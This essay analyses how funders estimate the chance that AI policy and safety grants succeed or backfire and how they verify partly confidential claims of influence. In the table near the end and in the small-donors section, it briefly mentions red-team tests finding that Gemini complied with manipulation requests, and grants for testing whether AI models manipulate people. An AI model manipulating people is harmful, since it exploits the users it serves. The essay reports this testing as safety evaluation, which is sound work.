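They average the scores within each stage to get a likelihood for that stage, then multiply the likelihoods together. They repeat this with the scores they expect if the funder pays for the campaign, and the difference between the two results is the campaign's estimated contribution. Suppose the three stages stand at 80%, 40% and 60%, which gives 19% overall. If a grant would raise adoption from 40% to 70%, the total becomes 34%, a gain of about 14 points. Spending the money on the agenda stage, already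 at 80%, could add less than five points.

The Western Energy Project, a group trying to limit oil shale leasing on public land, used this method and estimated that its involvement raised the chance of success from about one in five to about one in two. Its director said that low scores also prompted useful questions. The group noticed, for example, that it had been courting officials who lacked the authority to make the change it wanted. In Wyoming, a campaign to stop drilling in a mountain range lost its main champion when Senator Craig Thomas died in 2007. His successor took up the cause, and the campaign won in 2009. A funder who had checked the conditions in 2007 would have seen the odds fall and might have withdrawn too soon.

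Teles and Schmitt conclude that politics is too irregular for formulas to work, so funders need experienced people with good contacts. Barkhorn and colleagues agree that politics is irregular, but conclude that experienced people therefore need a formula to correct them. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only in regular environments with plenty of practice. An advocate who has just won through a publicity campaign, for example, will tend to favor publicity for the next problem too.

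The formula probably helps people notice what they have overlooked, but its percentages deserve less trust. Barkhorn and colleagues call their estimates starting points with large margins of error, and they give several examples but don't report how often such estimates came true. Their three stages share the weakness of the five-step chain, though three 50% chances multiply to 12.5%, while five multiply to about 3%.

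In a simpler version, the grantee supplies the numbers. Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, proposes in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* that funder and grantee agree in writing on a handful of outcomes before any money is paid. The grantee gives each outcome a probability, and the two score the list once a year. A climate group that worked with him in 2025 gave itself a 25% chance of protecting a federal loan subsidy and a 65% chance of getting a permitting bill through the current Congress. Having to state probabilities makes it harder for fundraisers to oversell, and a list full of 95% chances suggests that the group chose easy targets. Lewars says targets this clear are extremely rare in AI governance.

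Listing targets with probabilities takes a grantee little time, and it would be strange for a large funder not to ask for it. One reader who had worked at a grantee objected that it takes longer than the half-day Lewars suggests, particularly when several funders each want their own list. A few targets can't show whether the probabilities were sensible, though. If a group gives four unrelated bills a 25% chance each, all four will fail about a third of the time even if the forecasts are perfectly accurate.

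### If powerful AI arrives first

In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said AI systems could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example in the next 15 years. Many people in the field think there is less time than that. Health reform took decades, so a funder has to ask whether a law will pass in time.

Suppose a reporting law is certain to pass in the next 15 years, with every year equally likely, and the regulator then needs two years to get it working. If dangerous systems arrive in five years, the law has to pass within the first three, so it has a 20% chance of being useful. Multiplying the 3% from the earlier chain by 20% gives 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but a theory of change without dates leaves out the chance that the law will be ready in time.

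Short timelines also make it harder for funders to learn. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on how well people predict events ten or more years away and found little he could use. Many old forecasts were too vague to check, and few included a confidence level. The proper test would be to make precise forecasts now and wait ten years. Funders seldom look that far ahead. About half of the predictions that Prieto counted covered two years or less, and 13% covered four or more.

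Learning from outcomes would be slow even for a patient funder, as the last column of the table of chances above shows. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants like the Washington one, waits until each has run its course, and sees all 20 fail. That result would be likely if every step had a 40% chance of success, and not very surprising if every step had a 60% chance. After perhaps a decade, the funder still wouldn't know whether its original estimates had been too hopeful.

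A technical grant also depends on a long chain of steps, whose probabilities multiply in the same way. The four researchers' project has five: the signal has to exist, other teams have to reproduce it, and a company then has to adopt it, keep it working and act on its alarms. But the funder learns quickly whether the early steps succeeded. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*, for example, lets projects run for at most two years. If the signal exists and other teams reproduce it, two of the five steps are settled, and the chance of the whole chain succeeding rises from 3% to 12.5%. If the signal doesn't exist, the funder has lost one grant and can use the result to choose the next. Over five years, it could go through this cycle two or three times.

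The Washington group's funder can hope for a similar early result, since a member of Congress may introduce the bill in the first year. That would settle the first two steps as well, if the funder could be sure that the group had contributed. The remaining technical steps are also slow, and a company that adopts the method after dangerous systems exist is too late.

AI policy may not take as long as health care did. Nunn and Lugar went from a briefing to a consensus in weeks because the Soviet Union was collapsing. A serious AI accident could move Congress as quickly, and a group with a well-drafted clause would then matter a great deal. It makes sense for a funder who expects such a moment to pay people to be ready, even if they report no results three years in a row.

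A funder who expects little time and no such moment would do better with grants that need fewer steps to have an effect, such as advice to officials who are already writing a rule, or work on practices that AI companies could adopt without waiting for a vote. The governance call invited proposals of the second kind. Applying that preference to every grant is risky, because a foundation that paid only for changes it could see within two years would have given up on health reform in the 1990s. How patient a funder should be with AI policy depends mostly on when it expects dangerous systems to arrive, which it can't learn from grantees' progress reports.

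## Estimating the chance that a policy grant does harm

The estimates so far have assumed that if a policy grant fails, the funder loses only its money and some years spent waiting. But the Washington group could also make things worse. It could win an incident-reporting law that overwhelms the regulator with trivial reports, or irritate a committee chair so much that nobody on the committee raises the subject again. The badly designed law is an example of what funders call sign uncertainty, which means they can't tell whether success would do good or harm. The irritated chair is an example of backlash, which can damage a cause even when its goal is sound.

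### What a 20% chance of harm costs

Muehlhauser worked through an example in a footnote to the December 2020 Open Philanthropy post that opened with the Soviet warheads. A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing, so it yields 40 units on average, at $25,000 each. In his second version, the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The average falls to 20 units, so the cost per unit doubles to $50,000, even though the grant is still twice as likely to do good as harm.

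The cost climbs quickly if the chance of harm is any higher:

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Average result | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 units | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 units | $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 units | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 units | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 units | no net benefit |

Suppose a grant has a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and a smaller chance of doing 100 units of harm. An investigator who puts the chance of harm at 20% when it is really 30% will think the grant is twice as good as it is. Judging by Prieto's count, errors of that size are common. The harm may also be larger than the benefit. If it is 200 units, a 20% chance of it cancels the whole expected benefit.

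Open Philanthropy practised what it called "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. Muehlhauser pointed out that this approach can succeed despite many grants that do nothing, but only if far fewer do harm.

Funders usually handle risky grants by making a lot of them, which may not help much with policy grants. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants, each with a 40% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, and their results are unrelated. The chance that the 20 together do more harm than good is only about 9%. But suppose all 20 push for the same kind of law, which has a two-in-three chance of being a good idea, and each grant has a 60% chance of making any difference. Each grant still has a 40% chance of doing good and a 20% chance of doing harm, but the chance that the whole set does net harm is about one in three. Making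 20 more such grants won't lower that chance, but paying someone to find out whether the law is a good idea might.

### Disagreement about the goals

Muehlhauser's examples in 2020 were basic policy questions. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk or give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make politics less zero-sum through economic growth, or it might leave less time to prepare. He wrote that such doubts often kept his team from prioritising a goal. He also said he had encountered sign uncertainty more often in governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical alignment, though grants there had some too.

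In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Muehlhauser reported spending hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. He found "very little consensus" on which goals would do more good than harm, or even on whether slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before, partly because the field had more veterans. He had also found agreement harder to reach on AI than on preventing pandemics.

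This is one grantmaker's impression, and he gave no count for either kind of grant. He also worked on governance, so he had more chances to notice the problem there. Still, he was admitting a weakness in his own programme, which makes the comparison more believable. His account is also five years old. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the heads of all the major AI companies were calling for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Executives can be wrong about what is safe, but a funder who backs a slowdown today has far more people who agree with it than in 2021.

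Disagreement about a specific policy can be just as hard to resolve. In 2023 two senators proposed that companies should need a licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy argued that rules for the most powerful models would help smaller rivals by burdening only companies that already had vast resources. Both accounts are plausible, and a grant that promotes licensing would be harmful on the first and beneficial on the second. Specialists can't settle the question by rerunning an experiment.

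### Ways to backfire

Policy work can do harm even when it succeeds. The weak law that Teles and Schmitt warned about does more damage if it also overrides stronger state laws, and a group desperate to get its clause into a federal bill might accept that trade.

Other harms come from the campaign itself. An issue that becomes one party's cause may lose the other party's votes, whatever the bill says. Companies that had ignored a proposal may start lobbying against it. Congressional staff have little time for AI, so a failed proposal can use up time that a better one needed. Journalists may also write more about the funder than about the law.

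Each of these has plausible examples from the past few years, but it is hard to tell whether grants caused the trouble or whether opponents of AI regulation would have opposed it anyway.

### Fellows in Congress, 2023

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, Politico, 13 October 2023) described the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. The three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

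Critics told Bordelon that the fellows would steer Congress towards speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. A former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Others pointed to the funder's ties to AI companies. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Horizon's director replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen fellows for beliefs about AI risk.

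Four days after the story appeared, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The Washington Examiner later criticized the fellowship in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

This is the clearest case of funding causing backlash, because the article was about the funding. It is harder to find any harm to the policies the funder cared about. The fellowship carried on, and the senators' offices that answered Politico defended the arrangement or played down the fellow's role. Some offices may have quietly decided not to take a fellow, but a funder would probably never hear about that.

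In 2020, Muehlhauser's answer to uncertainty about whether policy grants would help or harm was to spend more on training people and giving governments better information, since that seemed useful whichever policies turned out to be right. Horizon was that sort of grant, yet it drew more hostile press than most advocacy does, which makes it an awkward example for cautious funders.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, one of the critics, also worried about officials' time. He thought Congress might give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so that a debate about extinction would crowd out everything else. Three years later, Congress had not moved on. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported the day after the November 2026 midterms that Democrats had repeatedly called AI a top priority. A staffer can still waste a month on the wrong proposal, but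 his fear that there would be only one chance looks mistaken.

### Two California bills, 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month.

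Companies nearly always fight bills that would make them liable, whoever funds the bills' supporters, so this fight shouldn't count as backlash against grants. It shows that strong opposition existed and that a sponsor with philanthropic money had helped a bill advance far enough to face it.

Whether the defeat did harm depends on what would have happened next without it. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 53 requires certain developers to publish their safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The failed bill may have made SB 53 easier to pass, or it may have kept California from getting a stronger law. SB 53 followed quickly, which slightly favours the first reading. It doesn't yet look like a weak law that has blocked a better one, since Hashim expects Congress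 to go further in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. That forecast depends on President Trump signing the result.

While SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed some of its critics. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reported that a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the group Encode, as he sat down to dinner with his wife. OpenAI requested all his private communications about SB 53. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

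OpenAI gave a different account. It had issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and might be working with OpenAI's competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards, and one of the company's lawyers told reporters that the important question was who was "really funding" the critics.

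Encode denied that Musk funded it and handed over no documents. Its criticism of OpenAI and its brief in the Musk case seem to have prompted OpenAI's subpoena, and its funding gave the company a reason to ask questions. So the episode is mainly evidence of opposition to advocacy. It also shows how a group's donors can become a weak point, especially if the group doesn't publish their names. The subpoena must have taken Encode's three full-time staff a good deal of time. But SB 53 became law, and OpenAI's head of mission alignment said publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

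### Campaign money, 2026

The largest test came in the 2026 elections, through super PACs, which may spend without limit on a race but may not coordinate with the candidate. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million from technology investors and executives. It wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

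Neither network is a foundation grantee in the usual sense, so their record is better evidence about well-funded advocacy than about grants. It is still relevant to the worry that advocacy mobilises opponents. One of Leading the Future's first big targets was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Industry donors were plainly reacting to laws like that one, which safety groups had wanted. To that extent the advocacy did mobilise opponents, though any success at regulating a rich industry probably would have.

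Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, from May 2026, described how Leading the Future's attacks on Bores also mobilised his side, encouraging other wealthy people to put millions behind him. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He still lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

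Transformer reported that Public First's support for Bores led his opponents to accuse him of being beholden to billionaires. The money itself caused the attack, as it did with Horizon. Nobody can say how many votes he lost because of it, and he also faced millions of dollars of hostile advertising.

By October, Leading the Future had the bigger problem with its donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from the company's staff, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described the industry's super PACs changing tactics in the face of "bipartisan backlash". So the best evidence that political money can turn people against its own cause comes from the industry's side, but safety donors have no obvious reason to think their own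 money couldn't have the same effect.

The November results are harder to interpret. Hashim wrote in Transformer that the industry's groups had done poorly and that the safety groups "won big", but Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, which has a stake in that conclusion. Stan reported a tally by Fortune of the closest races in which most Republicans with support from either camp lost, as one would expect in a Democratic landslide. Hashim also thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Leading the Future lost the one competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, after two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million there. But it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, so its wins are weak evidence too. A funder can learn almost nothing from the election about whether advocacy for AI safety provokes more opposition than support.

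### The debate without these groups

Advocacy funders can reasonably reply to much of this that AI was going to become political anyway. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped shape several important races, and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Opposition to data centres, however, has its own supporters and is a separate cause from the one safety funders mostly pay for.

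The risk of making AI a partisan issue also looks smaller among voters than one might fear. Hashim and colleagues report that in September 2026, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity. Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI the same week, but he was responding to the heads of AI companies, not to a grant-funded group.

If the reply is right, a funder should compare today's debate with one that has the same industry lobby and the same angry voters, but fewer people who know how to draft a reporting rule. This changes Muehlhauser's arithmetic. Suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points of possible harm would have been there without the grant. Then only five points count against it, so the grant is worth 35 units instead of 20, and each unit costs about $29,000. The benefits should be adjusted in the same way, since some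 of them would also have happened without the grant.

The argument that the AI debate would have happened without this funding is weaker for 2023, when fewer voters cared about AI and a small network could influence the debate more. Polls can't settle the question, because most were taken after years of funded advocacy, which may have changed opinion. Even if the debate would have happened anyway, the laws that funded groups want may not be good ones, and heavy funding for a mistaken proposal can still lead to a worse law.

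### Technical research can do harm too

AI policy work can provoke opponents to set up a $100 million super PAC, while technical research makes few enemies. The main danger of technical research is that it helps AI advance faster. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to help turn its language models into ChatGPT. It made the models better behaved and much easier to sell. Some safety researchers think this sped up a dangerous race, while others think companies would soon have found the method anyway and that the models are safer for it.

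A specialist can help a little more with a technical grant than with a policy grant, by testing whether a new method makes a model more capable as well as safer. But a funder can't learn from the test whether the gain in safety justifies a small gain in capability, or whether faster AI progress is bad. Muehlhauser's veterans could not agree on the second question in 2021.

The grant that people argue about most is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, in 2017. It had little to do with a particular method. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. A spokesman later said the money supported AI safety work and bought no equity. Critics think the grant gave money and respectability to an organisation that went on to lead the race they feared.

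By 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, more than 400 times as much as the grant. But early money can matter far more than its share of the total, and a respected safety funder's approval may have helped OpenAI hire. Influence over the company might have justified the grant, but that influence is hard to value. Helen Toner, a former member of Open Philanthropy's staff, was on the board that removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and she resigned. The board seat may have achieved something before then, but outsiders can't see what.

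It isn't clear that this was a technical grant. In his 2020 list, Muehlhauser guessed that between 35% and 90% of it supported governance work. The best-known candidate for a harmful grant in AI safety was therefore partly an attempt to influence how a company behaved. This fits his impression that uncertainty about whether a grant will do good or harm is more common in governance than in technical work. Funders also can't count on results to settle the question, since nine years later it is still unclear whether this grant did good or harm.

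### How funders limit the damage

Some funders ask for more opinions. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of outside organisations to comment on grants "where the balance of potential positive and negative impacts is in live debate". Its nine members include technical safety groups and the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Manifund reports that the fund asked them to mark 30 to 35 proposed grants as positive or negative, or to abstain. That is a lot of doubtful cases, given that the fund's main round recommended 115 grants that year. The panel has no veto, and the fund has corrected earlier statements that suggested it did.

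A panel like this makes sense when a funder worries that a grant's goal might be harmful, because people who share the funder's assumptions are unlikely to notice if it is. The panel is less useful when its members disagree, as Muehlhauser's veterans did, because the funder already knew it was uncertain whether the grant would do good or harm.

Funders also try to avoid embarrassment. Coefficient Giving has its communications team advise grantmakers on the risks of potential grants. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds says it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation because of a grantee's public statements, after an earlier grant to the same person had already gone out. Checks like these may catch people who are likely to cause a scandal, but they would not have flagged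 the Horizon fellowships, where the fellows behaved well and the objection was to who paid them.

Independence from the AI companies addresses that objection more directly. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving can't easily copy that rule, because it also wants to invest in for-profit companies that do safety and biosecurity work. Critics could easily accuse a funder of a conflict of interest if it owned shares in such companies while funding advocacy about the rules that govern them.

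On 22 October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would immediately donate any equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. It did so to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies funded this way. The sums could be large, since Coefficient Giving expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027, according to Manifund.

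The policy is a sensible answer to half of the 2023 criticism. It removes the fund's own motive to favour a company it has invested in, and it costs little, since the money still goes to a charity that Coefficient Giving has supported for 15 years. Some of the benefit could come back if a richer malaria charity let Coefficient Giving spend less on nets and more on AI, but that seems a stretch while the equity is worth an unknown amount and can't be sold for some time.

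The other half of the criticism was about people, and giving away shares does not change who the donors are. Moskovitz's personal stake in Anthropic dates from 2021, though he promised in 2023 to put any returns into philanthropy. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for new AI fortunes. If that happens, many of the people paying for AI policy work will have made their money at a company the policies would regulate, and reporters could easily repeat the 2023 article's criticism.

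## Checking a record that is partly confidential

Press stories like Politico's in 2023 also give policy groups a reason to keep quiet about their influence, so their best evidence is often the riskiest to publish. If the Washington group announced that it had written a clause in the incident-reporting bill, opponents could call the clause the work of a billionaire's lobby, and the committee staff might stop returning the group's calls.

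Officials who take advice usually want to present the result as their own office's work. They share drafts in confidence, and an adviser who leaks one won't be shown another. Some advice on AI also involves classified information, which the adviser can't legally publish.

Hazell couldn't describe some of the successes, so he could only tell readers "trust me bro" and suggest that serious doubters ask grantmakers in private. He may well be right about them, but a grantmaker whose policy grants had achieved very little could write the same thing.

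In his May 2026 post, Muehlhauser lists "special funder access to private information about grantees and grantee impacts" among Coefficient Giving's advantages. This access is surely an advantage over an outsider who sees only a website, but its value depends on who supplies the information and how the funder gets it.

### Calling people who were there

The obvious first step is to phone the congressional staffer who drafted the clause. In a comment in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lisa Ranghelli describes a project in which her team made such calls over five years to check advocates' claims about policy changes with policymakers, other groups and journalists.

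If asked whether the group was helpful, the staffer will nearly always say yes, because the staffer loses nothing by saying so and the office has a reason to keep the free research coming. More useful questions are where the wording came from, who else sent a draft, and what the office would have done without any of them. Former officials can answer more freely, but they forget details over time, and some now work at think tanks that want money from the same funder.

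Comparing separate accounts is a better check than any single call. The funder can ask the group's director, the colleague who attended the meeting, the staffer and a rival organisation to describe the same event, and should do so early, before they settle on a shared version. Innovation Network, a firm that evaluates nonprofits, learned the importance of prompt interviews while studying a coalition for immigration reform in 2006. The Senate had reached a bipartisan compromise and hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating, so the evaluators didn't want to interrupt the coalition's leaders with interviews. This left gaps in their data, especially about the coalition's dealings with policymakers and their staff.

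The firm's answer was the "intense period debrief", a structured interview held soon after the rush. Coffman and Reed describe the method in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*. Evaluators ask people, in a focus group or individually, what happened behind closed doors and how the campaign responded. A funder that wants to check a claim should choose individual interviews, because people in a focus group hear one another's answers.

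The funder should also choose whom to call, because a group that supplies its own references will supply its friends. Suppose 20 of the 70 meetings on the Washington group's list were trivial or never happened. A funder that checked five meetings at random would have an 82% chance of including at least one of the 20. This works only if the staffers answer, but a group that knows about the check in advance has less reason to pad its list.

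### When everybody knows everybody

References are much weaker evidence when the referees have been talking to each other. Suppose 90% of the people a funder might call would give a strong policy group a good reference, and 60% would give one to a mediocre group. A funder that starts out thinking the group is equally likely to be strong or mediocre, and then hears five good references from people who judged independently, should be about 88% confident that the group is strong. If all five are repeating one person's opinion, the funder should be only 60% confident.

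AI policy is a small field, and funders have made it more connected. A funder that calls a Senate office about an AI policy group may reach a Horizon fellow whose salary it helps to pay. Other policy groups can also have ties to the group being checked. Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, runs coordination groups in which about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity share intelligence and align their strategies. This may well make them more effective, but it makes them less independent as referees for one another.

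Rivals could expose an exaggerated claim, but they often have little reason to. The staffer won't issue a public correction, and another group that wanted the same clause may prefer to avoid a dispute. *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009) describes the pressure on advocates to "own" a victory that several groups worked for. A director whose grant is due for renewal will feel that pressure strongly. Outside checking was also rare at the time. In a 2008 survey of 211 advocacy organisations, 25% had done any evaluation of their advocacy, and 17% had ever worked with an outside evaluator.

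Coffman and Reed offer a modest tool for judging second-hand claims. Advocates rate how strongly a politician supports their issue and, from 1 to 3, how confident they are in that rating. A 1 means the information is third-hand or unreliable, such as when a politician professes to "love the issue" in a small meeting where it would be awkward to say anything else. A 2 means several sources agree but the information may not be fully verifiable. A 3 means the advocate dealt with the politician directly or heard the information from a trusted source.

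A funder could ask a grantee to mark its claims of influence in the same way, which would at least separate rumours from first-hand reports. But the claims with the top score would still be hard to check, because an advocate's best evidence is a direct conversation that nobody else heard. Even the identity of the campaign can be confidential. The advocates and funders who first used the method asked Coffman and Reed not to reveal which campaign it was.

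### Relying on insiders, inside or outside the fund

A funder can hire people who have worked in government, such as former committee staffers, who know whom to ask and can tell a polite reply from an enthusiastic one. Critics say AI safety funders employ too few such people. But former staffers tend to call their friends, who may share their views of which groups are serious. Their contacts also go out of date, and many committee staff will probably change in January, when Democrats take over Congress.

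Funders without such staff rely on the judgement of people in Washington. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders told an advocacy group that had applied for money that he or she was not a DC insider and was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Deferring to better-informed people is often sensible, but the applicant couldn't find out who those people were, whether they worked for competitors, or whether they had seen its work. Other recommenders thought that rival organisations had done more to change policy, but didn't name the changes. They may have promised not to, but that leaves an applicant who thinks they are wrong with no specific claim to dispute.

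The large funders don't all have the same information either. In the comments under his post, Muehlhauser wrote that he knew "specific information" about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees that made him pessimistic about them. He wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same choices. A commenter called Larks replied that sharing some of this information with the fund would be very useful.

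Larks's suggestion seems right for anything a funder can pass on. It would be odd for two organisations with the same aim to reach different decisions because only one had heard the bad news. Still, people speak frankly to a funder because they expect it to be discreet, and a rumour passed between funders can ruin a group that never hears the accusation. A workable compromise would be to tell the other fund whom to call and let it form its own view.

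### Documents under a confidentiality agreement

The Washington group could show the funder its second memo, the email it was sent with, and the committee's drafts from before and after, if the funder agrees to keep them private. The dates would show whether the group's wording came before the committee's, which makes it hard to invent a success outright, but not whether the staffer copied the clause from this memo or from one of the other two organisations that had asked for it. The group also chooses which papers to hand over. And a staffer who wrote a candid email to an adviser never agreed to let a foundation read it.

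A confidentiality agreement doesn't let a foundation review classified work, because the foundation can't give its staff security clearances. The most it can get is a former official's general assurance that the applicant's advice mattered.

If the funder declines to renew the grant because of something in the confidential papers, it can't explain why to the public or to the next funder the group approaches.

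Funders can check some policy influence without anybody's permission. US agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, and anyone can request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act doesn't cover Congress, where the Washington group does its work, so advice to a regulator is often easier to check than advice to a senator.

### Interviews with people who don't know the subject

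The "bellwether" method avoids relying on the group's friends. The Harvard Family Research Project developed it to evaluate the Packard Foundation's ten-year programme for universal preschool in California. A bellwether is an influential person whose job involves following a wide range of policy, such as a legislator, an editor or a business leader. According to Coffman and Reed, at least half of the interviewees should have no special connection to the issue, and none should know beforehand which issue the interview is about.

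The California interviewees knew only that the conversation would be about education policy for children. According to Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda*, the interviewer began by asking for the three issues at the top of the state's whole policy agenda, so any mention of preschool at that point was unprompted. Later questions were about preschool itself, including who its main advocates and opponents were and how likely the policy was within five years. Evaluators interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, none from organisations the foundation funded.

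A funder could do the same for AI policy by asking people in Washington about technology in general and seeing whether incident reporting comes up. It could then ask whose advice they take on AI, without naming a grantee. If several people with no link to AI safety named the Washington group, that would be impressive, because the group couldn't have arranged it. According to AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, evaluators can use these interviews after a campaign as well as during one.

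The results need careful interpretation, though. Suppose 10 of 40 interviewees (25%) put an issue in their top three in the first round and 28 of 70 (40%) do in the second. With samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The California rounds also differed in who took part, because the second added 30 people at the local level.

Even a real rise would show only that the issue had moved up the agenda, and a serious AI accident would do that as well as a successful campaign. The method also favours groups that many people have heard of. An adviser who quietly helped two staffers fix a bad definition might not come up in any of the 40 interviews, however much the definition mattered. So the method is a good check on a group that says it has changed the debate in Washington, but a poor one on a group that says it changed a clause in private.

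Forty interviews are also a lot of work for one $500,000 grant. It would make more sense for several funders to pay for one round every two years and share the answers.

### What an outsider can check

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) shows the kind of information about grants that usually becomes public. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five AI grants in those six months. One was $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy think tank, for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. The table lists the main claims about the think tank and, for comparison, two claims about groups that test AI models.

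| Claim | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| The think tank has worked directly with senior officials for several years | Very little. Lists of ministers' meetings may show some contacts, but not what came of them |
| Its newsroom has placed coverage in The Times, the Financial Times, the Guardian and BBC Radio | Whether the stories exist, though probably not who prompted them |
| Rebuilding the UK's safety institutions would cost far more than defending them | Nothing directly, since it is a forecast |
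| The US government's AI testing centre has adopted a data standard built by the EvalEval Coalition | Nearly all of it, by asking the centre or looking at how it records results |
| Google cut its Gemini model's compliance with certain manipulation requests by over 50 percentage points after FAR.AI's tests | The size of the drop, if both versions of the model are still available |

The claim about senior officials matters most for judging the think tank's influence on policy, and it is the hardest to check. Founders Pledge may have called those officials, but its readers have to trust its account of what they said. The newspaper stories are easy to find but are much weaker evidence of influence, because a story in The Times can be widely read without affecting policy.

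An outsider can confirm that Gemini changed without knowing who caused the change, since Google may have had its own reasons to improve it. But an outsider can't confirm even that much from the claim "worked directly with senior officials".

### Small donors

Someone with $5,000 to give can't do most of this checking. If an investigator's time costs $100 an hour, 20 hours of calls cost $2,000, which is 0.4% of a $500,000 grant and 40% of a $5,000 one. The calls would probably go unanswered anyway, because a Senate staffer might give twenty minutes to the largest funder in the field, but not to fifty donors asking about the same clause. Hazell's advice to ask a grantmaker privately was meant for people considering the job and doesn't help many others.

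Small donors therefore mostly have to follow a large funder or give to a fund. If Coefficient Giving declines to support a policy group, donors who follow it can't tell whether it learned something bad, thought the group fell just short of its bar, or never had time to look. A fund makes the decisions for its donors, but the Transformative AI Fund, the obvious choice, is too small to make many of them.

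The other option is to support work that a donor can inspect. Members of the Founders Pledge community added $100,000 to each of two of the five grants, both for testing whether AI models manipulate people. Two grants are too few to establish the donors' motives, and the tests' urgent deadline may have influenced them. But if many small donors choose work they can inspect, private advice to officials will depend on a few large funders. Those funders' mistakes will then be harder to notice, because nobody else will have seen the evidence.

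### Confidential evidence in technical work

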